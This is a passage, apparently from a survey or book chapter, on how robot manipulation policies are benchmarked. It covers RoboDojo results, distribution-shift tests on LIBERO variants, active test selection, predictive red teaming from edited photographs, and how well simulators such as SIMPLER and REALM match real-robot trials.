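In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make fixed tasks more demanding and harder to exploit. Their benchmark has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. They tested 30 policies in simulation but only ten on real robots. The best policy in simulation succeeded in 8.8% of trials. The real tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots, include inserting a charger, hanging mugs and packing a backpack. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task and had ten trials of each task. Three people who didn't know which policy was running scored every trial.

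π0.5 had the best real-world result, with 23 successes in 180 trials, or 12.8%. InternVLA-A1 was second with 7.2%, and DM0 never succeeded. Experienced people who controlled the same robots by teleoperation succeeded every time, so the robots' arms and cameras were good enough for the tasks. Chen and colleagues then tested three of the policies twice more on all 18 tasks. Their overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points across the three rounds, though results for single tasks varied much more.

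The overall scores are therefore repeatable on these tasks, but they may not apply to others. π0.5 and StarVLA-α came out in opposite orders in two tests with fixed tasks:

| Test | π0.5 | StarVLA-α |
|---|---|---|
| RoboChallenge, 11 tasks with one type of arm | 12.7% | 33.6% |
| RoboDojo, 18 tasks with three types of robot | 12.8% | 1.7% |

The two tests used different tasks, and different people prepared the policies. StarVLA-α's developers entered it in RoboChallenge, whereas Chen and colleagues trained all the policies for RoboDojo. Developers usually know best how to train their own policy. It's hard to tell how much of the reversal comes from who trained the policies and how much from the tasks, but neither result alone would justify calling one policy generally more reliable.

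RoboDojo has rules against cheating. Teams know the starting arrangements that determine their score, but the organizers also test each policy on hidden ones to check that the results are consistent. To appear on the verified leaderboard, a team must release its policy, code and trial videos. Companies can't fund the official evaluation or help run it.

These rules make it harder to memorize where objects will be, but teams can still focus on the benchmark's tasks. They are supposed to train on demonstrations of those tasks, and a company can keep adjusting its policy until it does well on them. This is allowed, but the better a team prepares for the test, the less its score resembles its success rate on chores it hasn't prepared for.

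The published results date from 3 July 2026, and the competition intensified soon afterwards. 雷峰网's *没有全科优秀，具身模型别想进入百万小时* reported on 31 August that Dexmal, which helped create RoboChallenge, had reached the top of RoboDojo. Gasgoo's *GenRobot Helps Simate Top the RoboDojo Embodied Intelligence Evaluation Leaderboard* (2026) reports that another company, Simate, took first place a month later, having used an automated research system to improve its policy. 邱's *客户不买单，具身智能的“第一”还值几个钱？* (2026) cites an informal count of 11 new models that had held first place by the end of September.

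Some people in the industry questioned whether the policies had improved or the companies had just become better at the test. Either could explain the rapid turnover of leaders. To find out, evaluators could test the successive leaders on new tasks of similar difficulty, without further training. If their success rates rose along with their RoboDojo scores, the improvement would be general.

### Tasks set by outsiders

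Companies have less opportunity to choose flattering tasks if somebody else proposes them. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published the "Humanoid Olympic Games", the household challenges on which Physical Intelligence based its "Robot Olympics", and demonstrated them himself. Each of the five categories had a bronze, silver and gold task. The gold tasks included buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American reported that Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away.

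Physical Intelligence attempted the challenges within months. It completed the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two, and said its robot was physically unable to do the other two gold tasks. For most tasks, the company collected less than nine hours of data and used it to train its latest model further. The resulting policies had an average success rate of about 52%. The company acknowledged that they were often inconsistent and said it hadn't done everything it could to raise the success rate.

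Holson's list kept the company from inventing tasks that suited its robot, but the company still decided how to set up each scene, ran the trials itself and knew the tasks before training. The 52% figure is therefore best read as the success rate after a few hours of preparation for each chore. The rate would probably be lower if a household asked for a new chore without supplying demonstrations.

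Potential customers can also set the tasks. In November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced the REAL Olympics, a contest whose tasks it had developed with 17 outside partners. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) lists warehouse logistics, car retail, household service and manufacturing among the settings. The academy's president, Wang Zhongyuan, told reporters that winning a single test doesn't show that a system can run stably in a real environment. According to 邱, the contest's final scores will also depend on how often people have to take over, how long a robot takes to deploy, and how well it recovers when something goes wrong.

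## Tests under changed conditions

Testers choose the conditions in which they measure a robot's success rate, and these are often close to the conditions in which the policy learned. The robot's users have different objects, furniture and lighting, and they phrase their requests differently. Researchers call this kind of difference *distribution shift*, because the situations in use come from a different probability distribution than those in the test.

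The best policies succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, but its tests closely resemble the training demonstrations. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that both use the same instructions, objects and backgrounds. Only the objects' starting positions differ, usually by too little to notice. A policy can therefore score well by repeating memorized movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for its usual place and tried to grasp the missing bottle. The robot made nearly the same movements when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

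Testers deliberately change the conditions and compare the results with the original ones to see how well the success rate holds up.

### What the robot sees, is told and has to do

Gao and colleagues sort changes by comparing each one with a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is *visual* if it alters the camera images at the start of a trial, *semantic* if it alters the instruction, and *behavioral* if an expert would have to move the robot differently. One change can have several of these effects, which gives seven categories:

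| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Visual | The plate is a different color |
| Semantic | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Behavioral | The carrot looks the same but is heavier |
| Visual and behavioral | The carrot starts in a different place |
| Semantic and behavioral | "Put carrot in sink" |
| Visual and semantic | An object has a new color, and the instruction names that color |
| All three | A zucchini replaces the carrot |

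The taxonomy divides these categories into 22 narrower types. The behavioral label is useful because a policy that only repeats familiar movements can handle a new plate color but not a carrot in a new place.

Gao and colleagues made 55 changes to four tasks on a real robot arm. They ran three vision-language-action models five times in each condition, for 885 runs in all. The models performed poorly under most types of change. They handled purely visual changes better than changes that required new movements, although new camera angles were also difficult. Most semantic changes also led to poor performance, even though all three models were built on language models.

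Success under one type of visual change predicted success under another well, with an average correlation of 0.84 across models. Between categories of change, the average correlation was only 0.02, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a lighting test about how a robot will handle new instructions. Even within the semantic category, success under one type of change didn't predict success under another. These correlations come from a few models with very few trials per condition, so their exact values are uncertain.

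More training data helped with some changes. A version of the OpenVLA model trained on a much larger collection of robot data succeeded 48% of the time under combined visual and behavioral changes, compared with 22% for a version trained only on a smaller dataset, Bridge V2. The version with more data didn't do significantly better with new camera angles or object shapes. In a second study, with 390 trials on a two-armed robot, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device could follow instructions in a new language, while two other policies almost always failed.

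### Small changes to a near-perfect benchmark

The Colosseum, a simulated benchmark from 2024, automatically varied the lighting, textures and camera angle of its scenes. A year later, researchers did the same to LIBERO. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, generated 10,030 variants of its tasks with seven kinds of change. On the original tasks, π0 had succeeded in 94% of trials and OpenVLA-OFT in 97%. The table gives their success rates on the variants, with those of a newer policy from *JevVLA* (2026):

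| Change | Variants | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | JevVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background textures | 1,076 | 81% | 93% | 87% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 69% | 74% | 84% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 59% | 80% | 81% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 79% | 76% | 83% |
| Camera position | 1,599 | 14% | 56% | 76% |
| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 6% | 32% | 66% |
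| All variants | 10,030 | 54% | 70% | 80% |

Changes to the background and lighting did the least harm, while π0 almost always failed if its arm started in a different pose. Some of the changes were large, though. Fei and colleagues moved the camera as much as 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, much farther than an accidental knock would move it.

OpenVLA-OFT achieved 80% success with reworded instructions largely because it ignored the words. When Fei and colleagues gave the policy a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, it almost always failed and tended to reach for the original object.

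By late 2026, the gap in success rates between original and changed tasks had narrowed. The policy in *Future Prediction as Training-Only Video Supervision for Pretrained VLA Policies* (2026) succeeded in 98.05% of standard trials and 85.15% of LIBERO-Plus variants. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reported 99.0% and 82.5%. These results are good by 2025 standards, but the first policy still failed nearly eight times as often on the variants as on the standard trials, and the second more than 17 times as often.

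Moving the objects is an even harder test. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) reports results for a LIBERO-PRO test in which objects swap places. The policies OpenVLA, π0 and X-VLA each succeeded in at most 2% of trials in any group of tasks, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38%.

A high score in clean conditions isn't a dependable way to choose between policies. *InternW0* (2026) uses a simulated benchmark to compare policies trained only on tidy scenes. Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 77.8% in tidy scenes to 1.9% in randomized ones, while GigaBrain-0.7 scored 66.8% in tidy scenes and 67.9% in randomized ones.

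The size of a change matters as well as its kind. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered only the robot's hardware and setup, including its camera mounts, calibration and gripper pads. The changes had five levels of severity, ranging from a 2-degree camera twist or a 1 cm shift of the robot's base to a 25-degree twist or a 15 cm shift. The average failure rate of eight policies rose from 7% with no change to 9%, 16%, 23%, 41% and 49% at the five levels.

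Testers can't always tell in advance which setting will be the hardest. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the GR00T-N1.7 model's success rate fell from 63% to 29% as the camera shift became more severe, but rose from 72% to 81.5% as the test with distracting objects became more severe.

Training a robot on the kinds of changes a benchmark tests can raise its score without making it robust in general. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus variants. The extra training raised success with a moved camera from 59% to 79%. When they miscalibrated the arm, which makes it move in slightly the wrong direction but doesn't alter the camera images, the two versions succeeded 67% and 66% of the time.

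### The same changes on real robots

Tests on real robots are much smaller, but they show similar drops in success. In *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), researchers moved the target object and put a different one in its usual place. In simulation, π0.5's success rate fell from 97% to 22%. On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in all ten ordinary trials of each of two tasks. With the objects rearranged, it succeeded in one of ten trials of the first task and in none of the second.

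The same study shows why success under a changed condition can be misleading. Hiding the target object from the cameras lowered π0.5's simulated success only to 93%, probably because the policy had learned where the object usually was, which helps only if the object stays there.

The effect of a change also depends on the task. When the researchers slightly delayed the images from one of the real robot's cameras, π0.5's success fell from 100% to 20% on a pick-and-place task but stayed at 100% on a simpler task of moving an object. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a training method meant to make policies less sensitive to camera position. With the camera in new positions, the method raised success on a task with a headphone stand from 5 to 14 of 30 trials, while the policy trained with it succeeded in all 30 trials on a task with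 a laptop lid.

Other real-world tests change several things at once. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) compares familiar conditions with ones in which the robot, workspace or object placement differed from the training data. The policy's success rate fell from 67% to 43% at folding towels, and from 58% to 24% on a set of tasks with another robot. Such tests are probably closer to what a customer would experience than tests that change one thing, but they don't show which difference caused the failures.

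### Choosing which combinations to test

A kitchen may have dim light, a high counter and an unfamiliar mug at once. Seven kinds of change at five levels each give 5⁷, or 78,125, combinations. Testing each one once, at a minute per trial, would take 54 days without a break.

Testers could skip most tests of combined changes if the effects of single changes combined predictably. For example, if a robot succeeds 90% of the time normally, 70% in dim light and 60% with a moved camera, and each change reduces success by a fixed proportion, it would succeed in 0.7 × 0.6 / 0.9, or 47%, of attempts with both changes. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success was consistently lower than this calculation predicts. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, found that the losses in progress scores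 from different changes roughly added up. Adding the losses in the example gives 90 − 20 − 30, or 40%. Adding losses always gives a lower result than the first calculation when both changes do harm, so both findings suggest that the first calculation overestimates performance under combined changes.

Liao and colleagues also developed a way to choose the most informative combinations. They trained π0 further on three tasks, such as picking up a block and setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table and the position of a camera. To check the method, they first ran all 2,331 feasible combinations on a real robot. Then they used the recorded results to simulate a tester who could afford only 100 trials per task:

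1. The tester runs 30 random combinations and gives each a progress score.
2. A statistical model uses these scores to predict the score of every untested combination, along with its uncertainty.
3. Software picks the combination whose result should be the most informative.
4. The tester runs it and adds the score to the data. The software updates the model and returns to step 3.

The model assumes that similar conditions give similar results. In one version, called a Gaussian process, the similarity between two combinations x and x′ is

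k = exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the value of one factor, such as table height, and ℓᵢ sets how quickly similarity fades as that factor changes. The software estimates each ℓᵢ from the results, so a factor that hardly matters gets a large value.

Suppose the model starts with a predicted score of m for every combination, and the first trial scores y. If n is the random variation between trials as a fraction of the model's initial variance, then for a combination with similarity k to the tested one,

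new prediction = m + k(y − m) / (1 + n)

remaining variance = 1 − k² / (1 + n), as a fraction of the initial variance

If m is 0.5, n is 0.1 and the first trial is a complete success, the prediction for a nearby position with a similarity of 0.9 rises to 0.91, and 26% of the variance remains. For a distant position with a similarity of 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.55, and 99% of the variance remains. The next trial is therefore more useful at the distant position. The same calculation can be done for many trials using matrices.

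The simplest rule for step 3 is to pick the combination with the most uncertain prediction. The rule that worked best is to train several neural networks on the same scores and pick the combination on which they disagree most, after allowing for random variation. Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy of 100 random trials. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (2025) had earlier used a similar approach to choose which policy to test on which task.

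The savings could be smaller in practice, because a tester who follows the software's choices may have to move the table and camera more often. The method also covers only the factors the testers thought to vary, and only over the range they tried. Liao and colleagues found that table height had the smallest effect on their robot, but they tested only one new height, halfway between two used in its training.

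### Predicting failures from edited photographs

*Red teaming* is a deliberate search for conditions in which a system fails. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures without running the robot in the new conditions. Their software uses an image-editing model to add a change, such as a person near the table, to photographs from the start of ordinary trials. A vision-language model then picks the best of four edited versions, or rejects them all if none shows the right change.

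The software next runs each edited image through the robot's policy and measures how much the policy's internal representation differs from those of familiar images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it flags the image as unusual. Majumdar and colleagues set the threshold using the robot's known success rate, so for a robot that normally succeeds 65% of the time, the software flags about 35% of ordinary images. The predicted success rate is the share of images it doesn't flag. If it flags 80% of the images with blue lighting, it predicts 20% success under blue light.

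More than 500 trials on real robots tested the software's predictions for two grasping policies under 12 changes in conditions. The software correctly predicted that a different table height would reduce one policy's success rate far more than a person standing nearby would. The new height cut that policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and measured success were 0.8 and 0.7. Part of the error comes from the real trials, since a rate measured in 20 trials is typically off by about nine points when the true rate is near 50%. That could account for most of the first policy's error but not the second's.

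This accuracy is good enough for deciding which conditions to test or train for first. When the team collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. But an error of ten points is too large to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%. The software also can't detect a change that doesn't appear in the images, such as a heavier object.

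### From test results to failures in use

As with the dishwasher's plates and wine glasses, the failure rate in use is a weighted average:

failure rate in use = Σ wᵢ × fᵢ

Here wᵢ is the share of attempts that take place in condition i, and fᵢ is the failure rate in that condition.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of attempts in familiar conditions, which make up 80% of its work, and in 60% of attempts in changed conditions, which make up the rest. Its overall success rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. It fails 12% of the time, compared with 5% in familiar conditions alone, and two thirds of its failures happen in changed conditions.

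With the same two success rates, different shares give these results:

| Share of work in changed conditions | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.75% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 12% |
| 30% | 15.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% |

If a company guesses that changed conditions make up 10% of the work and the real share is 30%, its customers will see nearly twice as many failures as it predicted.

A small sample can cause errors of about the same size. If the 60% success rate came from 12 successes in 20 trials, its 95% interval is 39% to 78%, so the overall failure rate could be from 8% to 16%. The shares may take less work to measure, because nobody has to run the robot. The company could examine photographs and requests from 100 randomly chosen jobs. If 20 of them involved changed conditions, the interval for the share would be 13% to 29%, and the corresponding failure rates would be 10% to 15%.

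"Changed conditions" also covers many kinds of change. On LIBERO-Plus, the JevVLA policy failed in 12% of the variants with new lighting and 34% of those with a new starting pose. The benchmark's overall score counts every variant equally, as the formula in *ELMO* (2026) shows. Because the benchmark has more variants with image noise than with background textures, noise has about 50% more influence on the score.

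Weights can even determine which policy looks more reliable. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares a reasoning model with π0.5 on four types of change from LIBERO-PRO:

| Change | Reasoning model | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Different task in the same scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| Reworded instruction | 73.3% | 95.8% |
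| Altered objects | 60.2% | 96.0% |
| Average | 62.1% | 53.3% |

The reasoning model has the better average. But if new tasks and swapped positions together made up less than about 38% of the changes in use, π0.5 would fail less often. (This assumes that the two types in each half of the table are equally common.)

Testers who search for failures distort the measured failure rate further, because they deliberately concentrate on difficult conditions. Suppose a tester runs the robot from the first example 50 times, 40 of them under changed conditions. The tester can expect about 16.5 failures, or 33%, although the robot would fail only 12% of the time in use.

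The tester can correct for this by weighting each trial by its condition's share of use divided by its share of the test. Each changed trial then counts as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter of a trial, and each familiar one as 0.8/0.2, or four trials. The expected failure rate is (16 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 4) / 50, which is 12%. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. The corrected rate is imprecise here because it relies heavily on only ten familiar trials. If the changed trials go as expected, the estimate would be 8% with no failures in those ten and 16% with one.

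The correction works only if the tester knows how likely the test was to include each condition. An engineer who keeps trying odd lamps and cups until the robot fails usually doesn't know this. Weighting also can't make up for a condition that the test left out. If nobody tried a wet glass, the tester has no failure rate for wet glasses to put into the sum.

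## Simulated tests compared with real ones

A simulator lets researchers test a policy on thousands of glasses, lamps and tables without moving any of them by hand. Many of the success rates in the previous section came from the simulated benchmark LIBERO and its variants. But the policies in those tests usually learned from demonstrations in the same simulator, so their scores are better evidence about training methods than about any physical robot. To learn about a real robot, researchers take a policy trained on real data, run it in a simulator, and compare the results with trials of the same policy on the real arm.

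### How a physics simulator produces a trial

A physics simulator computes the motion and contact of a robot and objects from physical equations. A typical trial has five steps:

1. The tester places three-dimensional models of the robot, table and objects in a virtual scene and gives each object a mass and a friction coefficient.
2. The simulator draws the scene from the position of each robot camera. The policy receives these images with the instruction and the joint readings.
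3. The policy outputs a chunk of movements, and a simulated controller turns each target position into motor forces. A common kind pulls each joint toward its target like a spring, while a damping term slows it down.
4. The simulator moves time forward by a fraction of a second, works out which surfaces are touching, and computes the contact and friction forces on each object.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the objects' positions satisfy the success criterion or time runs out.

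*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that later projects have often copied or tried to improve on. SIMPLER divides each second of a trial into 500 steps, and one consumer graphics card can compute 3,500 steps per second, so a trial runs about seven times faster than on the real robot.

Each part of this process can differ from reality. Rendered images have slightly wrong colors, shadows and textures, and some policies are sensitive to these errors. Octo-Base, one of the policies tested in SIMPLER, never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colors but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the recolored arms. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* said simulated images still fell short of real ones.

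The same command can also move a real arm and a simulated one differently. When Li and colleagues replayed a real robot's commands for picking up a can, the untuned simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path and missed the can.

Friction and contact are difficult to simulate because nobody has measured the relevant properties of most household objects. Li and colleagues estimated densities from web searches and GPT-4's answers, and set friction according to the material. When they varied a can's mass, the gripper's friction and the friction in a cabinet's joints within plausible limits, success rates changed by up to 15%. The simulated results still tracked the real ones well, so rough guesses may be good enough for ranking policies. But an uncertainty near that size would hide the difference between failure rates of 2% and 10%.

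Dividing time into steps causes further errors. A fast object can pass through a thin one between two steps without the simulator detecting a collision. *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company X Square Robot that reduces this problem by checking for collisions continuously between steps.

Simulated tests can easily leave out delays. A simulator can pause the scene while the policy computes its next movement, but in a real test a rolling cup keeps moving. By default, X2Real gives the policy camera images that are one step old. This delay speeds up the software and isn't meant to match a real robot's delay. The difference in delay could matter a great deal, as it did for π0.5 when researchers delayed a real robot's camera images.

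Soft objects such as cloth and cables are even harder to simulate, because their shape changes with every contact. SIMPLER and *RoboLab* use mostly rigid objects. *AutoEval* compared its self-resetting robots with SIMPLER but left out its cloth-folding task because SIMPLER's software couldn't simulate it.

### Two measures of agreement

Suppose researchers have tested several policies both ways. Let Rᵢ be policy i's real success rate and Sᵢ its simulated one, with averages R̄ and S̄. The *Pearson correlation* measures how close the pairs come to lying on a straight line:

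r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The Pearson correlation coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line.

Li and colleagues added the *mean maximum rank violation*, or MMRV, which measures how badly the simulator could mislead someone choosing between policies. For each pair of policies, the violation is

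V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise

The MMRV is the average, over all policies, of each policy's largest violation. It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

Here are four policies' failure rates in reality and in two imaginary simulators:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 52% | 2% |
| B | 8% | 54% | 4% |
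| C | 16% | 58% | 8% |
| D | 24% | 62% | 12% |

Both simulators have a Pearson correlation of exactly 1 and an MMRV of 0, although all their failure rates are wrong. Simulator X makes policy A look useless, while simulator Y makes every policy look twice as reliable as it is. X also understates the difference between A and D. D fails six times as often as A in reality, but only about a fifth more often in X.

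If a simulator reversed A and B but got everything else right, those two policies would each have a violation of 0.04 and the MMRV would be 0.02. Reversing C and D, which are twice as far apart, would give an MMRV of 0.04. An ordinary rank correlation would be the same for both mistakes.

This weighting has a drawback for reliable robots. If several policies all succeed between 95% and 99% of the time, the MMRV can't exceed 0.04 even if the simulator ranks them in exactly the wrong order. Li and colleagues point out that the Pearson correlation, by contrast, can change drastically with small chance differences in the real trials when policies perform similarly. Neither measure helps much in determining whether a simulator can distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one.

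Combining tasks can also inflate the Pearson correlation. Suppose policies A and B succeed 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task with real robots, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. A simulator gives 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one. It ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks, but the correlation across the four pairs is 0.96 because it correctly shows that one task is harder. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task. It also reports a version of MMRV that compares methods within each task, which would reveal this error.

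### SIMPLER's original results

Li and colleagues tried to make their simulator realistic enough to rank policies, without copying every detail of the real scene. They first replayed recorded commands in the simulator and measured how far the simulated gripper's position and angle differed from the real gripper's. They then used software to search for the joint stiffness and damping that minimized this error. To make the simulated images more realistic, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real colors and textures onto the objects and the arm.

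They compared six policies on three kinds of task with a Google robot: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. The first row of the table gives the results with matched images. The second comes from averaging over many scenes with random lighting, backgrounds and textures. The third uses no trials at all, only the difference between each policy's movements and those in recorded demonstrations:

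| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with matched images | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Simulation with randomized images | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Error on recorded demonstrations | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The whole project, including tests with a second robot, used about 1,500 trials. Matching the simulated images to real ones was useful only when done thoroughly. In a smaller test with three policies and the drawer tasks, the average gap between simulated and real success was 27 percentage points with no matching and 14 with everything matched. When the researchers matched the background and the drawer but not the robot arm, the gap was 25 points and the policies were ranked less accurately than with no matching. They suspect that visual inconsistencies within a scene disrupt the policies.

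The simulator was also good at predicting which changes would lower success. On average, new plain-colored table textures lowered real success by 4% and patterned ones lowered it by 25%. In simulation, the drops were 2% and 24%. The simulator had also shown Octo-Base to be more sensitive than another policy, RT-1-X, to the arm's appearance. Li and colleagues tested this prediction by wrapping the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two.

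These results justify using SIMPLER to choose between policies like the ones in the study, but those policies were unusually easy to rank. Three of the six were the same model, RT-1, at the start of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to tell a barely trained policy from a finished one. Even the best version's 14-point gap is larger than most failure rates a customer would accept.

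### When the simulator picked the wrong policy

AutoEval's developers gave SIMPLER a harder test in 2025. They ran six policies 50 times each on four tasks, both in simulation and on a real arm. The table gives successes out of 50, with the simulated count first and the real one second. People scored the real trials. The last two rows are calculated from these counts:

| | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant to basket | Eggplant to sink |
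|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 32, 40 | 2, 46 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Open π0 | 34, 24 | 24, 45 | 45, 7 | 6, 47 |
| Octo | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 0 | 3, 0 |
| SuSIE-LL | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| SuSIE | 0, 2 | 41, 13 | 7, 0 | 0, 0 |
| MiniVLA | 30, 32 | 23, 49 | 10, 38 | 2, 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| MMRV | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0 |

Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, put a toy eggplant in a sink in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones. The 95% intervals for the success rates, 6% to 24% and 84% to 98%, are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. When the same policy had to move the eggplant from the sink to a basket, simulation overestimated its performance, with 45 successes in simulated trials but only 7 in real ones. Raising all simulated success rates to correct the first error would therefore have made the second estimate worse.

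The sink task is a real version of the worked example. The simulator correctly ranked Open π0 first and has an MMRV of 0, but it gave a failure rate of 88% for a policy that failed 6% of the time on the real robot. The basket and drawer-closing tasks are more worrying for someone choosing a policy. Open π0 was far better than MiniVLA at the basket task in simulation, but far worse in reality. In simulation, SuSIE was the best at closing the drawer and OpenVLA almost always failed, but on the real robot SuSIE succeeded in 26% of trials and OpenVLA in 92%.

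AutoEval suggests that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others. It also built the drawer scene by following SIMPLER's instructions and added the sink task to an existing SIMPLER scene, so some of the errors may come from that work, though the basket task was SIMPLER's own. By comparison, AutoEval's real robots, which reset and scored themselves, had an average correlation of 0.94 with trials run by people and an MMRV of 0.015.

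SIMPLER's results would still have been useful for making a shortlist. The policy that ranked first in simulation was also the best in real tests on only one of the four tasks, but the best policy in real tests was always among the simulator's top three. Picking three of the six policies at random for each task would have kept all four winners only one time in sixteen. The simulator did this well partly because Octo and SuSIE-LL performed so poorly that almost any test would have eliminated them.

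### Newer simulators

A newer study, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), compared three simulators using the same five policies, including π0, π0.5 and two versions of GR00T. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks as closely as they could between simulation and a real DROID arm, then ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones under four kinds of change. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real results, which is the Pearson correlation calculated on the policies' ranks instead of their success rates:

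| Simulator | Appearance | Layout | Instructions | New objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Not tested | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

REALM had the best average, but each number is based on the ranking of only five policies. A random ranking would reach a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The real ranking was also uncertain, because for each kind of change, each policy had only five real trials per task, or about 45 across the nine tasks. The large differences between columns may therefore be partly noise.

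The study also examined whether each simulator exposed the same weaknesses as tests on the real arm. On the real arm, new objects hurt the policies most, followed by changes in layout, and REALM showed the same order. In VLA-Arena, layout was the biggest problem by far, so a team relying on it might collect demonstrations with different layouts when it needed different objects.

Training the policies a little further on data from REALM raised the simulator's average rank correlation to 0.88. The study warns that too much of this training can make policies memorize fixed movements. The extra training also makes the policy in the simulator different from the one on the robot, which may be acceptable for ranking but makes a failure rate harder to interpret.

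RoboLab, which is NVIDIA's benchmark, has 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks and ran each policy ten times on every task. All the policies had learned to control the robot from real data. Its developers compared four of them with their ratings in RoboArena, the test in which evaluators at different institutions choose their own tasks:

| Policy | Success in RoboLab |
|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% |
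| π0 | 5.0% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% |

RoboArena ranked these four policies in the same order as RoboLab, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The Pearson correlation between RoboLab's success rates and RoboArena's ratings was 0.68. This agreement is encouraging because the two benchmarks used different tasks and RoboLab's designers didn't have to copy any particular room. But RoboArena's ratings measure only relative strength, so they don't show whether π0.5 would fail 72% of the time on real versions of RoboLab's tasks.

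X2Real built simulated copies of eight real tasks and tested a single policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, on all of them. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.74 for success rates and 0.84 for progress scores. These rose to 0.96 and 0.99 without three tasks that required precision. Because X2Real tested only one policy, the figures show how well the simulator predicts which tasks are difficult, but not whether it ranks policies correctly.

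Two of the tasks show why matching success rates can be misleading. The policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. These rates are fairly close, but the real robot picked up the spoon on its first attempt, while in an example from the simulator it needed about ten, and its developers saw similar behavior in nearly every simulated trial. Missed grasps were harmless, so the policy could keep retrying, and its success rate hid the simulator's errors. In the other task, the policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. After a failed placement in simulation, the glasses' legs could fold up, leaving the policy in a situation it had never seen, where retrying couldn't help.

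A simulated robot can therefore finish the same tasks as a real one but behave differently. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the paths that the real and simulated robots follow as well as their success rates. This comparison would have revealed the difference in the spoon task.

### Rebuilding real scenes from photographs

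Projects such as PolaRiS and RobotArena ∞ build their simulated scenes from real images or video. A common technique is *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many soft, colored blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the original photographs. Software can then draw the scene from new camera positions, with realistic lighting and textures.

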